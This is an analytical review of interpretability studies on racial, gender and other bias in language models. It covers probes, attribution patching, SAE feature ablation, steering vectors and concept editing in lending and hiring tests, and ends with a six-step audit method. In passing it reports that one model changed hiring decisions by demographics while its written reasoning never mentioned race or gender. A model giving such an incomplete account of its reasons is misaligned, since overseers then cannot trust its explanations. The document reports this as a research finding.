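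In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more hedges, tag questions and other features more common in women's writing. Models generally gave simpler and less formal replies to that style. Adding a typically male or female name to the request had virtually no effect on the replies, even though a probe could identify the name's gender with 72 per cent accuracy. The probe used activations from Llama-3.2-3B, but the paper's results on replies come from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so this is only suggestive evidence that a single model detects a name's gender and ignores it.

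### Stereotypes in four languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compares how readable stereotypes are inside a model with how much they influence its answers. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, using questions about age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

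In one of them, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to identify who was uncomfortable with it. The text doesn't include this information, so the right reply is that the question cannot be answered. Llama gave that reply in Turkish but chose the grandfather in the other three languages. When the text also included the detail that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

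To find where stereotypes are readable in the model, the team used questions whose text contradicts the stereotype. They appended either the correct answer or the stereotyped one, averaged the activations over the whole text, and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. The probes did best in the middle layers, with average F1 scores peaking at 0.85 to 0.90. Probes trained on random labels performed at chance, so those trained on the real labels weren't just fitting noise.

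The probes may have been detecting something other than stereotypes, though. The stereotyped answer was always wrong, so a probe could succeed by detecting that an answer contradicts the text. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar direction for correct answers, using questions that weren't about social groups.

To find where stereotypes influence the answer, the team used attribution patching. This estimates what would happen if the model's activations on one input replaced those on another. One input, called clean, should lead to the correct answer, and the other, called corrupted, to the stereotyped one. The estimate for a layer is

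attribution ≈ g · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

This is the same product as before, where g is now the gradient of the correct option's lead over its strongest competitor, computed on the corrupted input. In one comparison, only the clean input contained the evidence that settles the question. The other was between cases where the target answer contradicted the stereotype and cases where it matched the stereotype.

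| Model | Layers | Probes peak at layer | Attribution detectable from layer | Attribution peaks at | Distance between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 11 | last layer | 53% of depth |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 21–23 | 17 | last layer | 48% of depth |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21–23 | 17 | last layer | 36% of depth |

The distances in the table are between peaks, as Tumurchuluun and colleagues point out. They don't establish that a model first represents a stereotype and only uses it much later. In all three models, attribution became detectable several layers before the probes reached their peak.

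### Does the method put the peak at the end?

Attribution would probably peak at the last layer even if stereotypes affected the answer only in the middle layers. The model computes its answer from the last layer's activation at the last token, so replacing that activation with the clean one gives exactly the clean answer, whichever layers caused the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) similarly note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component copied from a clean run already reflects every clean component before it.

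Suppose the correct option leads by 3 points on the clean input and trails by 1 on the corrupted one, a difference of 4. Layer 15 brings half of the relevant information to the last token, and layer 25 brings the other half. Replacing the last token's activation in the corrupted run with the clean one would have an effect of 0 at layer 10, about 2 at layer 20, and 4 at the last layer. The last layer gets the highest score even though it contributed nothing. Replacing the activations at every token would have an effect of 4 at every layer, because the rest of the run would be identical to the clean one. Neither method would normally produce a peak in the middle layers.

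In Llama, mean absolute attribution appears to have risen early and then stayed roughly level for many layers. It was 0.394 at the last layer and 0.237 across all 32. If it was close to zero before layer 11, it must have averaged about 0.36 over the remaining 21 layers. Most of the influence would then have been present near layer 15, where the probes peaked.

Attribution patching is also an approximation, because it treats the rest of the model as linear. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, found that it works badly for whole residual-stream activations, which Tumurchuluun and colleagues used. He expects it to work best near the end of a model. He suspects layer normalisation is one cause of the errors, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing it from GPT-2 did not improve attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that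 the method can miss components that matter. Some of the low values in early layers could therefore be errors.

Van Koevering and Field found nearly the opposite pattern using patching. They replaced Llama's activations on requests in the women-associated style with its activations on the matching requests in the other style. This changed the output most in layers 0 to 7. However, the two requests contain different words, and the measure counts any change in the predicted text, including changes unrelated to gender. The two studies looked at different biases, so they don't contradict each other, but neither curve is a good basis for deciding where to intervene. Patching only what each layer adds to the residual stream would be more informative.

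### Removing features one at a time

Ablation offers a partial check on the attribution results. Tumurchuluun and colleagues took candidate features from four public sets of SAEs. For each ambiguous question, they compared how active the features were on the stereotyped answer, such as "grandfather", and on the alternative, such as "grandson". They kept the features that best distinguished the two answers. Of the features kept from one set, Llama-Scope, 139 had public descriptions, and 123 of these matched the social category they were selected for. The features included groups for autism, depression, pronouns and family roles.

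This match is limited evidence of bias. "Grandfather" and "grandson" differ mainly in age, so a feature that separates them is likely to be about age. It is a group feature, and the comparison does not show that it connects old people with difficulty using phones. Also, only 139 of the 1,741 features that the team kept from Llama-Scope, or 8 per cent, had descriptions.

The team then ablated features from the residual stream one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes, in English, Spanish and Dutch.

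| Set of SAEs | Features active at once | Average change in bias score | Ablations that lowered bias | Features with similar effects across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 | −0.055 | 62.5% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 | −0.016 | 58.1% | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 7% |

Ablation often raised bias. For disability, it raised bias by an average of 0.28 with Llama-Scope and lowered it by an average of 0.09 with Gemma-Scope. A feature for a group can support associations that contradict a stereotype as well as ones that match it, so its label doesn't predict what removing it will do. The tiny averages for the two multilingual sets are unsurprising. About 82 per cent of Qwen-Multi's 32,768 features are active at once, so it is hardly sparse, and removing one feature probably changes very little.

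The ablation procedure also replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Unless the baseline run used the reconstruction too, the measured changes include the effect of reconstruction errors.

A feature's layer had almost no relation to whether removing it raised or lowered bias. In Llama-Scope, features in later layers had slightly smaller effects. The correlation between depth and the size of the effect was −0.19 for features that acted alike across languages and −0.12 for the rest. If stereotypes had most of their influence at the last layer, one would expect later features to have larger effects.

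The team counted a feature's effects as similar across languages if their standard deviation divided by their average size was below 0.5. For example, effects of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 give about 0.2. Between 6 and 18 per cent of features passed this test for languages, and none passed it for social categories.

With only three languages, a feature can easily pass by luck. If its three effects were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, it would pass 7 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. So the 6 or 7 per cent of features that passed in three of the sets are no evidence of shared effects, though the 18 per cent in Llama-Scope probably are. Passing by luck is much harder with more categories to compare, which may partly explain why no feature passed that comparison. A feature chosen for words about age is also unlikely to change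 stereotypes about age and body size by the same amount.

### Equal approvals, different activations

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, examines a model whose decisions look fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned Google model with 48 layers. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and of white Americans in the other. The model could reply only "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

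The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white applicant and 10 in favour of the Black one. Higher credit scores led to more approvals, so it wasn't deciding at random.

Tripathy and Buckmann then used the activations at the last token to compute a difference-in-means direction from white to Black names at each layer. Its length grew from near zero to about 1,200 at the penultimate layer, then dropped to about 8 at the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it just before answering.

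Both changes may have simpler causes. Activations generally get longer with depth, often by several orders of magnitude, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). In an example from *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), the average length in Llama-3.2-1B rose from about 9 to 942. In the mortgage study, the racial difference was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it didn't grow relative to them.

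The drop at the end may come from the final normalisation, which rescales the activations before the model computes its answer. The Hugging Face software that Tripathy and Buckmann used normally reports the last layer's activations after this step.

### Turning approvals into denials

A difference of 1 per cent could still matter, so Tripathy and Buckmann tested it by steering the model on 100 pairs:

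new activation = old activation + α × (Black average − white average)

The model originally approved 32 of the 100 applicants with white names. Steering towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of these approvals into denials when α was 40. But for applicants with Black names, steering towards the white average rarely changed the decision, whether it was originally a denial or an approval.

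Steering in late layers had little effect, although the difference vector is longest there. This contrast with the middle layers is the study's best evidence that bias can be readable at a layer without having much influence on the answer there. The vector's length is unlikely to explain the contrast, since the same α gives a push of about the same relative size at layers 24 and 46. By the late layers, the direction may be almost perpendicular to the one that separates "A" from "B", with too few layers left to convert one into the other.

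The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether the model normally uses the applicant's race. An α of 1 corresponds to the actual average difference between the groups, but the steering ranged from 5 to 40 times that strength. At its strongest, it was about 40 per cent of the length of the activation itself. The original audit is better evidence of what happens at normal strength. In that audit, changing the name altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, with no clear preference for either group.

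The small sample is a lesser problem. If steering had flipped all 32 approvals, the true rate for similar applications would very probably be above 90 per cent. But all 32 came from one kind of form, so they are not enough to show how the model would treat other applications.

Strong steering can also disrupt a model without making it biased, and the forced choice between two letters hides this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two letters together had less than half of the probability at the layers where steering had an effect, so Tripathy and Buckmann didn't treat the model's changed decisions as reliable.

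Qwen2.5-14B gave reliable results, but with the opposite asymmetry. It also approved both groups about equally, but steering worked better on applicants with Black names, and was most effective in later layers than in Gemma. If both models had learned the same prejudice about who repays loans, they should show the same asymmetry. The reversal suggests that the asymmetry depends on details of each model, possibly including which letter a strong disturbance favours. "A" always meant approval, so repeating the test with the letters swapped would help check this.

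As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann built directions from pairs of names associated with the same race. These directions were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions, so swapping one name for another is not enough to produce the main result. But the authors do not report rescaling the placebo directions, so the same α gave a weaker push, which would change fewer decisions whatever the direction represented. The Black and white names may also differ in other ways, such as how common they are or how the tokeniser splits them. A fairer placebo would use random and same-race directions, all scaled to the length of the racial direction.

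Length is an even bigger problem for a further test, in which they added the differences from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The layer 46 difference turned every approval into a denial with an α of only 10. They conclude that the late difference is an amplified version of a signal that matters for the decision. But if the layer 24 difference had a length of 100 (an invented figure) and the layer 46 difference a length of 1,200, the layer 46 difference would shift the activation by 12,000 with an α of 10, while layer 24's own difference would shift it by only 4,000 with an α of 40. The activation at layer 24 would itself have a length of only about 10,000, since the layer 24 difference is about 1 per cent of it. A shift larger than the activation itself could change decisions for many reasons.

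Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changes to the prompt or a little further training could bring out a racial gap in approvals, so equal approval rates in one test don't guarantee equal treatment under other conditions.

### Why did the SAEs find no race feature?

Tripathy and Buckmann used public SAEs at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 to look for race features. For each feature, they estimated how much its activity differed between Black and white names after accounting for the financial details. None of the features with the largest differences had anything to do with race. They suggest that either the model spreads information about race over many features, or the dictionaries, with about 16,000 entries, were too small to isolate it.

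They could have tested the second explanation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced these SAEs, lists dictionaries of about 64,000, 256,000 and a million entries for the same four layers. Google's download page for a smaller model in the same series, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, generally recommends the 64,000 and 256,000 sizes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 entries for studying behavioural traits, but says smaller dictionaries may also be useful.

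A larger dictionary might not be enough. Chanin and colleagues and *SAEBench* (2025) both found more absorption in larger dictionaries of the previous generation, so a general race feature could fail to activate on names that have their own features. The newer SAEs use a training method that should reduce this. Ahsan and Wallace found a race feature in Gemma 2 with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, so dictionaries of that size are not always too small. But some of their hospital notes contained the term "African-American", whereas names were the only clue to race in the mortgage applications.

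Distributed coding is also plausible. Hu and colleagues found neurons connected to race through countries, surnames and history, and a name could weakly activate many such associations. Successful steering is compatible with this, because a difference-in-means direction adds up all the small differences, however many features they involve. But steering is equally compatible with a single feature that the dictionary missed, so we can't use its success to tell which explanation is right.

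A third possibility is that the difference was too small for an SAE to capture. It is 1 per cent of an activation's length, and so 0.01 per cent of the squared length. Its share of the variation between texts could be larger, because much of an activation may be the same for every text. Even so, an SAE trained to minimise squared error would reduce that error little by using a feature for it. These are also JumpReLU SAEs, so a weak signal may not reach a feature's threshold. And Tripathy and Buckmann ranked features by the raw size of the difference in activity, so a weak but consistent race feature could rank below strong, noisy ones.

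The name may be a better place to look for a race feature than the last token, where the model is about to give its decision. If one appears at the name, or in a larger dictionary, the original search was too narrow. If the difference is still spread thinly over many features at every dictionary size, distributed coding becomes much more likely.

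## Does changing a feature or direction make a model fairer?

Changing a model's activations can make its decisions fairer, but the evidence is strongest for directions that researchers computed from labelled groups. In a study of hiring, editing such directions cut racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points to below 2.5. Results for sparse features are more mixed. Removing them one at a time often raised bias in the multilingual study, and an earlier experiment on Claude showed that a feature can have nearly the opposite effect to the one its label suggests.

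### Steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports an early test of whether steering features could reduce bias. The test covered 29 features from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for gender roles, ageism, racism, political views and neutrality. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20, called steering factors.

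Scores on MMLU and on a test of biomedical questions stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 features at factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. At a factor of 12 on the "gender bias awareness" feature, Claude responded to an unfinished sentence about a nurse by discussing the number of men in elementary school teaching.

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous, like the earlier one about the grandfather and the cab. For these, the right answer is "cannot be determined", and choosing the stereotyped person counts as bias.

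Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent. It also increased the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent, with falls of 17 per cent for age and 7 per cent for disability. These figures all appear to be percentage points. Anthropic estimated each answer from only ten samples, so a change as small as 3 per cent could partly be noise.

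Changing a feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered bias, but it slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, and the rest contain the answer. Accuracy may have fallen because the model replied "cannot be determined" more often, which would make it look less biased on the ambiguous questions but get more of the others wrong.

The mismatch between features' labels and their effects was even clearer in the political tests. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9 points.

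This can happen because an SAE's encoder determines which text activates a feature, while steering uses the decoder direction d. By the approximation in the previous section, adding αd to the activations changes an answer's score by about α(g · d), whatever text activates the feature. The gradient g differs between questions, so adding the same αd can affect gender and age questions in unrelated ways.

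Prompts can have odd side effects too, so the unpredictability isn't limited to sparse features. In the study's appendix, Anthropic reports that Claude gave anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time when told it generally supported abortion rights, and 41 per cent when told it strongly supported them.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

A better way to choose features is to start with a decision and find which features influence it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

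They tested it on a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, and its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. It could therefore learn to recognise gender instead of profession and still get every training example right. Reweighting the data could not fix this, because it included no female professors or male nurses.

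SHIFT first estimates how much each feature affects the classifier. Attribution patching would use the gradient at the feature's current strength f, but that can miss a feature whose effect levels off. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten strengths between zero and f:

effect of the feature ≈ f × average gradient

Suppose a feature has a strength of 3, and the classifier's score rises point for point with that strength up to 1, then stays flat. Removing the feature would lower the score by 1, but attribution patching would estimate an effect of zero because the gradient at 3 is zero. Averaging the gradient over several strengths gives a better estimate. At the ten strengths from 0 to 2.7 in steps of 0.3, the gradient is 1 four times and 0 six times, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by 3 gives an estimate of 1.2, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

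This step produced a list of 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages that most strongly activated it and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. These included features that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those 55 features still set to zero.

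To see what the classifier had learned, they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Matches gender" in the table is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. Because the groups are equal in size, a classifier that ignores gender should match about 50 per cent of the time.

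| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features closed 26.6 points of the 31.1-point gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data, and retraining closed the rest. Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though the bias would still have helped the classifier fit the training data, so there is good evidence that the removal was thorough.

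The human judgements were also accurate. When Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender, profession accuracy was the same as with the features people had chosen. Removing 55 neurons chosen with labels raised profession accuracy only to 75.5 per cent. However, these "neurons" include coordinates of the residual stream, as in the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues.

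### Would deleting a few words work as well?

The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Ten of the 55 removed features came from the embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84 per cent overall and 58.5 per cent for the worst group.

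The post's simplest alternative uses no SAE. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trains a classifier on the biased data. With activations from layer 1, the classifier was 93.7 per cent accurate overall and 89.2 per cent accurate for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With layer 4, which the original study used, accuracy was only 86.5 per cent. So SHIFT did better at the same layer, but someone who just wanted a fair classifier could have used layer 1 without SAEs.

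Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had already found much the same pattern. Removing features only at the embeddings gave 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the full set of locations and 90 per cent for a single TopK SAE at layer 4. The layer 4 result shows that the method doesn't need access to the embeddings, but a layer 4 feature could still be carrying forward the information that a biography contains "she".

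A reply under the post accepts the criticism but maintains that SHIFT worked as intended, because the classifier could have recovered gender from whatever the ablations left behind and didn't. The reply acknowledges that SHIFT did not beat a simple baseline and may fail wherever deleting words fails, and it calls the existing evidence that SHIFT would work more generally very weak. It also notes that SHIFT can reveal a misleading cue nobody had noticed, an advantage over deleting words, which requires knowing the cue in advance.

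Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model and added a task on Amazon reviews, where the classifier could confuse a product's category with whether the review was positive. They also repeated the biography task with a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Its classifiers relied mostly on profession even when gender predicted it perfectly, so the team had to remove profession features to make the classifiers better at recognising gender. This measures how well an SAE separates the two concepts, but it no longer tests whether removing features reduces gender bias.

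The post recommends trying SHIFT on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can learn to favour irrelevant qualities. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a similar method, which generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features related to format, and suppresses them while the reward model runs. A preference for certain formatting is very different from racial or gender bias, but it does arise in practice.

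### Hiring gaps that survived anti-bias prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a more realistic decision without relying on sparse features. They asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using real résumés and changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another told the models neither to favour nor to harm historically disadvantaged groups.

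In simple versions of the task, the gaps between groups were small. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these changes, the gaps reached up to 12 percentage points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

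The effect was hard to predict. Information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but adding the demand for top candidates brought it back. Deleting the diversity language found on Meta's careers page made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, but its written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

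Part of the increase may come from how many candidates the models accepted. On average, Mistral accepted 87 per cent in the simple setting and 40 per cent in the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a preference for one group can change few decisions. Suppose all candidates are equally strong, and being in the favoured group raises the log-odds of acceptance by 0.46. The gap would be about 11 points at an average acceptance rate of 40 per cent, but only about 5 points at 87 per cent. The observed gap in the simple setting was even smaller, at 2 points, so the difference in acceptance rates probably explains some of the change but not all. A small gap is weak evidence that a model has no preference if the model accepts nearly everyone in the test.

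### Moving activations to the midpoint

To reduce these gaps, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, a variant of ablation. They began with short invented scenarios in which the person's race or gender varied, and computed the average activation for each group at every layer. For groups A and B, the edit is:

u = (mean A − mean B) / σ, rescaled to length 1

b = ½(u · mean A + u · mean B)

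new activation = v − (u · v − b)u

Here v is the activation being edited, and σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate, so noisy coordinates count for less. The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along u. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint, at every token and layer, once for race and once for gender.

Suppose u is (1, 0), and the groups average 5 and 3 along it. Moving the activation (5, 2) to the midpoint, 4, gives (4, 2), whereas ordinary ablation would give (0, 2). If readings along u are normally between 2 and 6, a reading of 0 is outside the range the later layers were trained on. In preliminary tests, ordinary ablation worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 but damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

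The edit may not remove all the information about a group, because dividing by σ tilts u away from the difference between the group averages. If that difference is (2, 1) and σ is (2, 0.5), the tilted direction is (1, 2), or (0.45, 0.89) at length 1. Editing along it leaves a difference of (1.2, −0.6) between the averages, which a probe might still detect. The aim was to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, and an edit can achieve that even if a probe can still detect them.

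Editing the four open models reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The directions came from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés. This is encouraging because an earlier attempt by other researchers to remove race had generalised poorly across prompts.

The edit also worked when the résumé contained no name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. Because the edit used a direction built from other racial cues, this suggests that race was at least part of the reason for the preference, although the universities also differ in other ways.

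### What the edit costs

The edit lowered MMLU scores only slightly in three of the four models. Its effect on how many candidates the models accepted was sometimes much larger:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
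| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

These acceptance rates are for the realistic setting. In the simple setting, they changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. With two groups of equal size and a gap of 12 points, raising everyone to the favoured group's rate would increase the average by only 6 points. An equally large gender gap could add another 6, for a total of 12. The edit must therefore also have made this model more lenient in general. An employer who noticed this could correct for it with a stricter threshold.

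The tests also used no detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white candidates and two genders. A pair of group averages gives one direction, so extending the method to many racial groups would probably require editing several directions at once.

### Steering vectors for eight kinds of bias

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, tried to steer a model away from stereotyped answers instead of hiding group membership. They built one steering vector for each of eight categories in BBQ, such as age, disability and religion, using 300 pairs of prompts per category. The two prompts in a pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, which marked a more stereotyped answer in one prompt than in the other. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences in activations between paired prompts.

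The model was Mistral 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. The two kinds of answer became easy to separate at around layer 13, and steering also began to work best there, so the team used layers 13 and 14. They chose the steering strength on separate questions. These are the average results on new BBQ questions, with MMLU as the check on general ability:

| Method | Average BBQ accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
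| No intervention | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Instruction to be fair | 61.1% | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning on BBQ | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Steering vectors | 65.0% | 46.8% |

Steering gave the largest average gain and did the least damage, but the alternatives look unusually weak. MMLU questions have four options, so the fine-tuned model was barely better than guessing, and better training settings might have avoided this. Surprisingly, one sentence asking for fair answers lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points, which may have more to do with this particular 2023 model than with prompting.

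In Siddique and colleagues' results, prompting did better than steering on religion, although they say steering improved on prompting in every case. Steering raised accuracy from 51.2 to 58.0 per cent, while prompting reached 65.7. On StereoSet, a test of which sentences a model assigns a higher probability, the religion vector made the score worse.

Accuracy on BBQ is also an imperfect measure of fairness. For an ambiguous question, the less stereotyped answer in a training pair may be "cannot be determined", so the vector could partly represent a tendency to choose that option, much like the neutrality feature in Claude. Separate results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions would help show whether it does. However, the vectors also improved results on CLEAR-Bias, which includes questions with only two options and no way to abstain, so they probably do more than encourage abstention.

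### Why did prompts work on hospital notes but not in hiring?

In the clinical study, telling models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in most tasks, while ablating race features hardly changed the answers. The hiring results seem to be the reverse, but the two studies tested very different interventions.

The clinical ablations removed a few sparse features from at most five layers, so they left any other information about race untouched. Affine editing changed activations at every layer and token, using a direction that adds up all the average differences between the groups, whether or not an SAE had found a feature for each one. Their different results are therefore poor evidence that race is harder to remove in medicine than in hiring. Applying affine editing to the paired hospital notes would test this much better.

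The prompts are also difficult to compare. The clinical researchers compared answers with and without an instruction. In the hiring study, every condition included an anti-bias instruction, even those with the edit, so the results show that a gap remained with the instructions but not how large it would have been without them. Some instructions may have reduced a larger gap, or overcorrected, as one did in the clinical study's cocaine task. The instructions can't fully explain the hiring gap, because the same ones left only small gaps in the simple setting.

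The length and context of the prompt may also matter. In the simple hiring task and the clinical task, the model had a document, a question and an instruction. The realistic hiring task added pages of company culture and sometimes a demand for exceptional candidates, which can weaken the instruction's effect on the answer. An edit to the activations applies whatever the prompt contains, which is probably its main practical advantage. Its main disadvantage is that it requires access to the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not edit those models.

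### Do SAEs help once the groups are labelled?

Labelled examples usually make an SAE unnecessary for detecting a concept, as the earlier comparisons with probes showed. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for using SAEs to steer. It used AxBench, a test in which a model has to follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while bringing in an unrelated topic, such as baseball. Another model rates the result from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction and including the topic. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. In the original AxBench study, SAE features did worse than several simple methods.

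Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features had poor labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used the tags their writers had chosen as labels. For each site, they looked for features that were active throughout posts with a particular tag but rarely active in others, and kept the 50 best matches. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features then worked about as well as LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning, but still not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt.

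So features can steer well if researchers choose them with labelled data. But SAEs were supposed to make labels unnecessary, and the 50 best matches include only topics for which the dictionary has a good feature. Stopping race from influencing a decision is also harder than adding baseball to a poem, because it means blocking every pathway through which race has an effect, whereas one pathway is enough to add a topic.

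SAEs have a clearer advantage when the labels can't separate the concepts. If the data contain only male professors and female nurses, a difference-in-means direction would mix gender with profession, and removing it would make the classifier worse at its task. SHIFT avoids this by separating that difference into features that a person can judge one by one. Karvonen and Marks avoided it without an SAE by using scenarios in which only the demographic details changed. When an auditor can write such examples, the simpler difference-in-means method is usually better.

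SAEs might also help find biases nobody has thought to label. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks used attribution patching to rank SAE features by their influence on the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features near the top seemed to show larger gaps once the researchers added realistic details. If this held up, an SAE could help detect a bias that a simple test misses. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

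## What can an audit conclude from a model's internal features?

An auditor can use internal features to help explain why a model treats two groups differently. Features alone can't show that it does, because a model may represent race or gender without using it in its decisions. Failing to find such a feature doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, either. An audit should therefore start with the model's decisions and examine its features afterwards.

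### An audit in six steps

Take a model that screens loan applications, and an auditor who wants to know whether it treats applicants differently by race.

| Step | Positive result | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race, and check that the model recognises the signal | The pairs can reveal a response to race | The remaining steps can't, whatever they find |
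| 2. Compare the decisions | The model treats the two versions differently | Any average gap on these applications is probably too small for the test to detect |
| 3. Compare the features | The model represents race, or something that goes with it | This dictionary has no detectable race feature at the chosen layers and tokens |
| 4. Change the features and measure the gap again | The features contribute to the gap | The gap may depend on other parts of the model |
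| 5. Make equally large changes along random directions, and along directions from pairs within one group | These do much less, so the effect depends on what differs between the groups | These do as much, so step 4 may only show that disturbing the model changes its decisions |
| 6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with another dictionary | The finding doesn't depend on one SAE | The feature may be peculiar to one SAE, but the gap in decisions remains |

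The usual signal in step 1 is a name. The auditor can check it by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which group each name suggests. Names also suggest age, class and religion, so it helps to repeat the audit with a different signal.

If step 2 gives a null result, the auditor should report how large a gap is still compatible with the data. In the mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, 22 of 1,500 decisions changed with the name, 12 in favour of the white applicant and 10 against. The study used McNemar's test, which counts only those 22 pairs and treats each one as a coin toss. An exactly even split has a probability of about 17 per cent, and every other split is at least as uneven as 12–10, so the p-value is 0.83. The result would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the split had been 17–5 or more uneven. The data are still compatible with a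 gap of about 0.75 percentage points in favour of white applicants. For a lender with 100,000 applicants from each group, that would mean 750 more approvals for white applicants.

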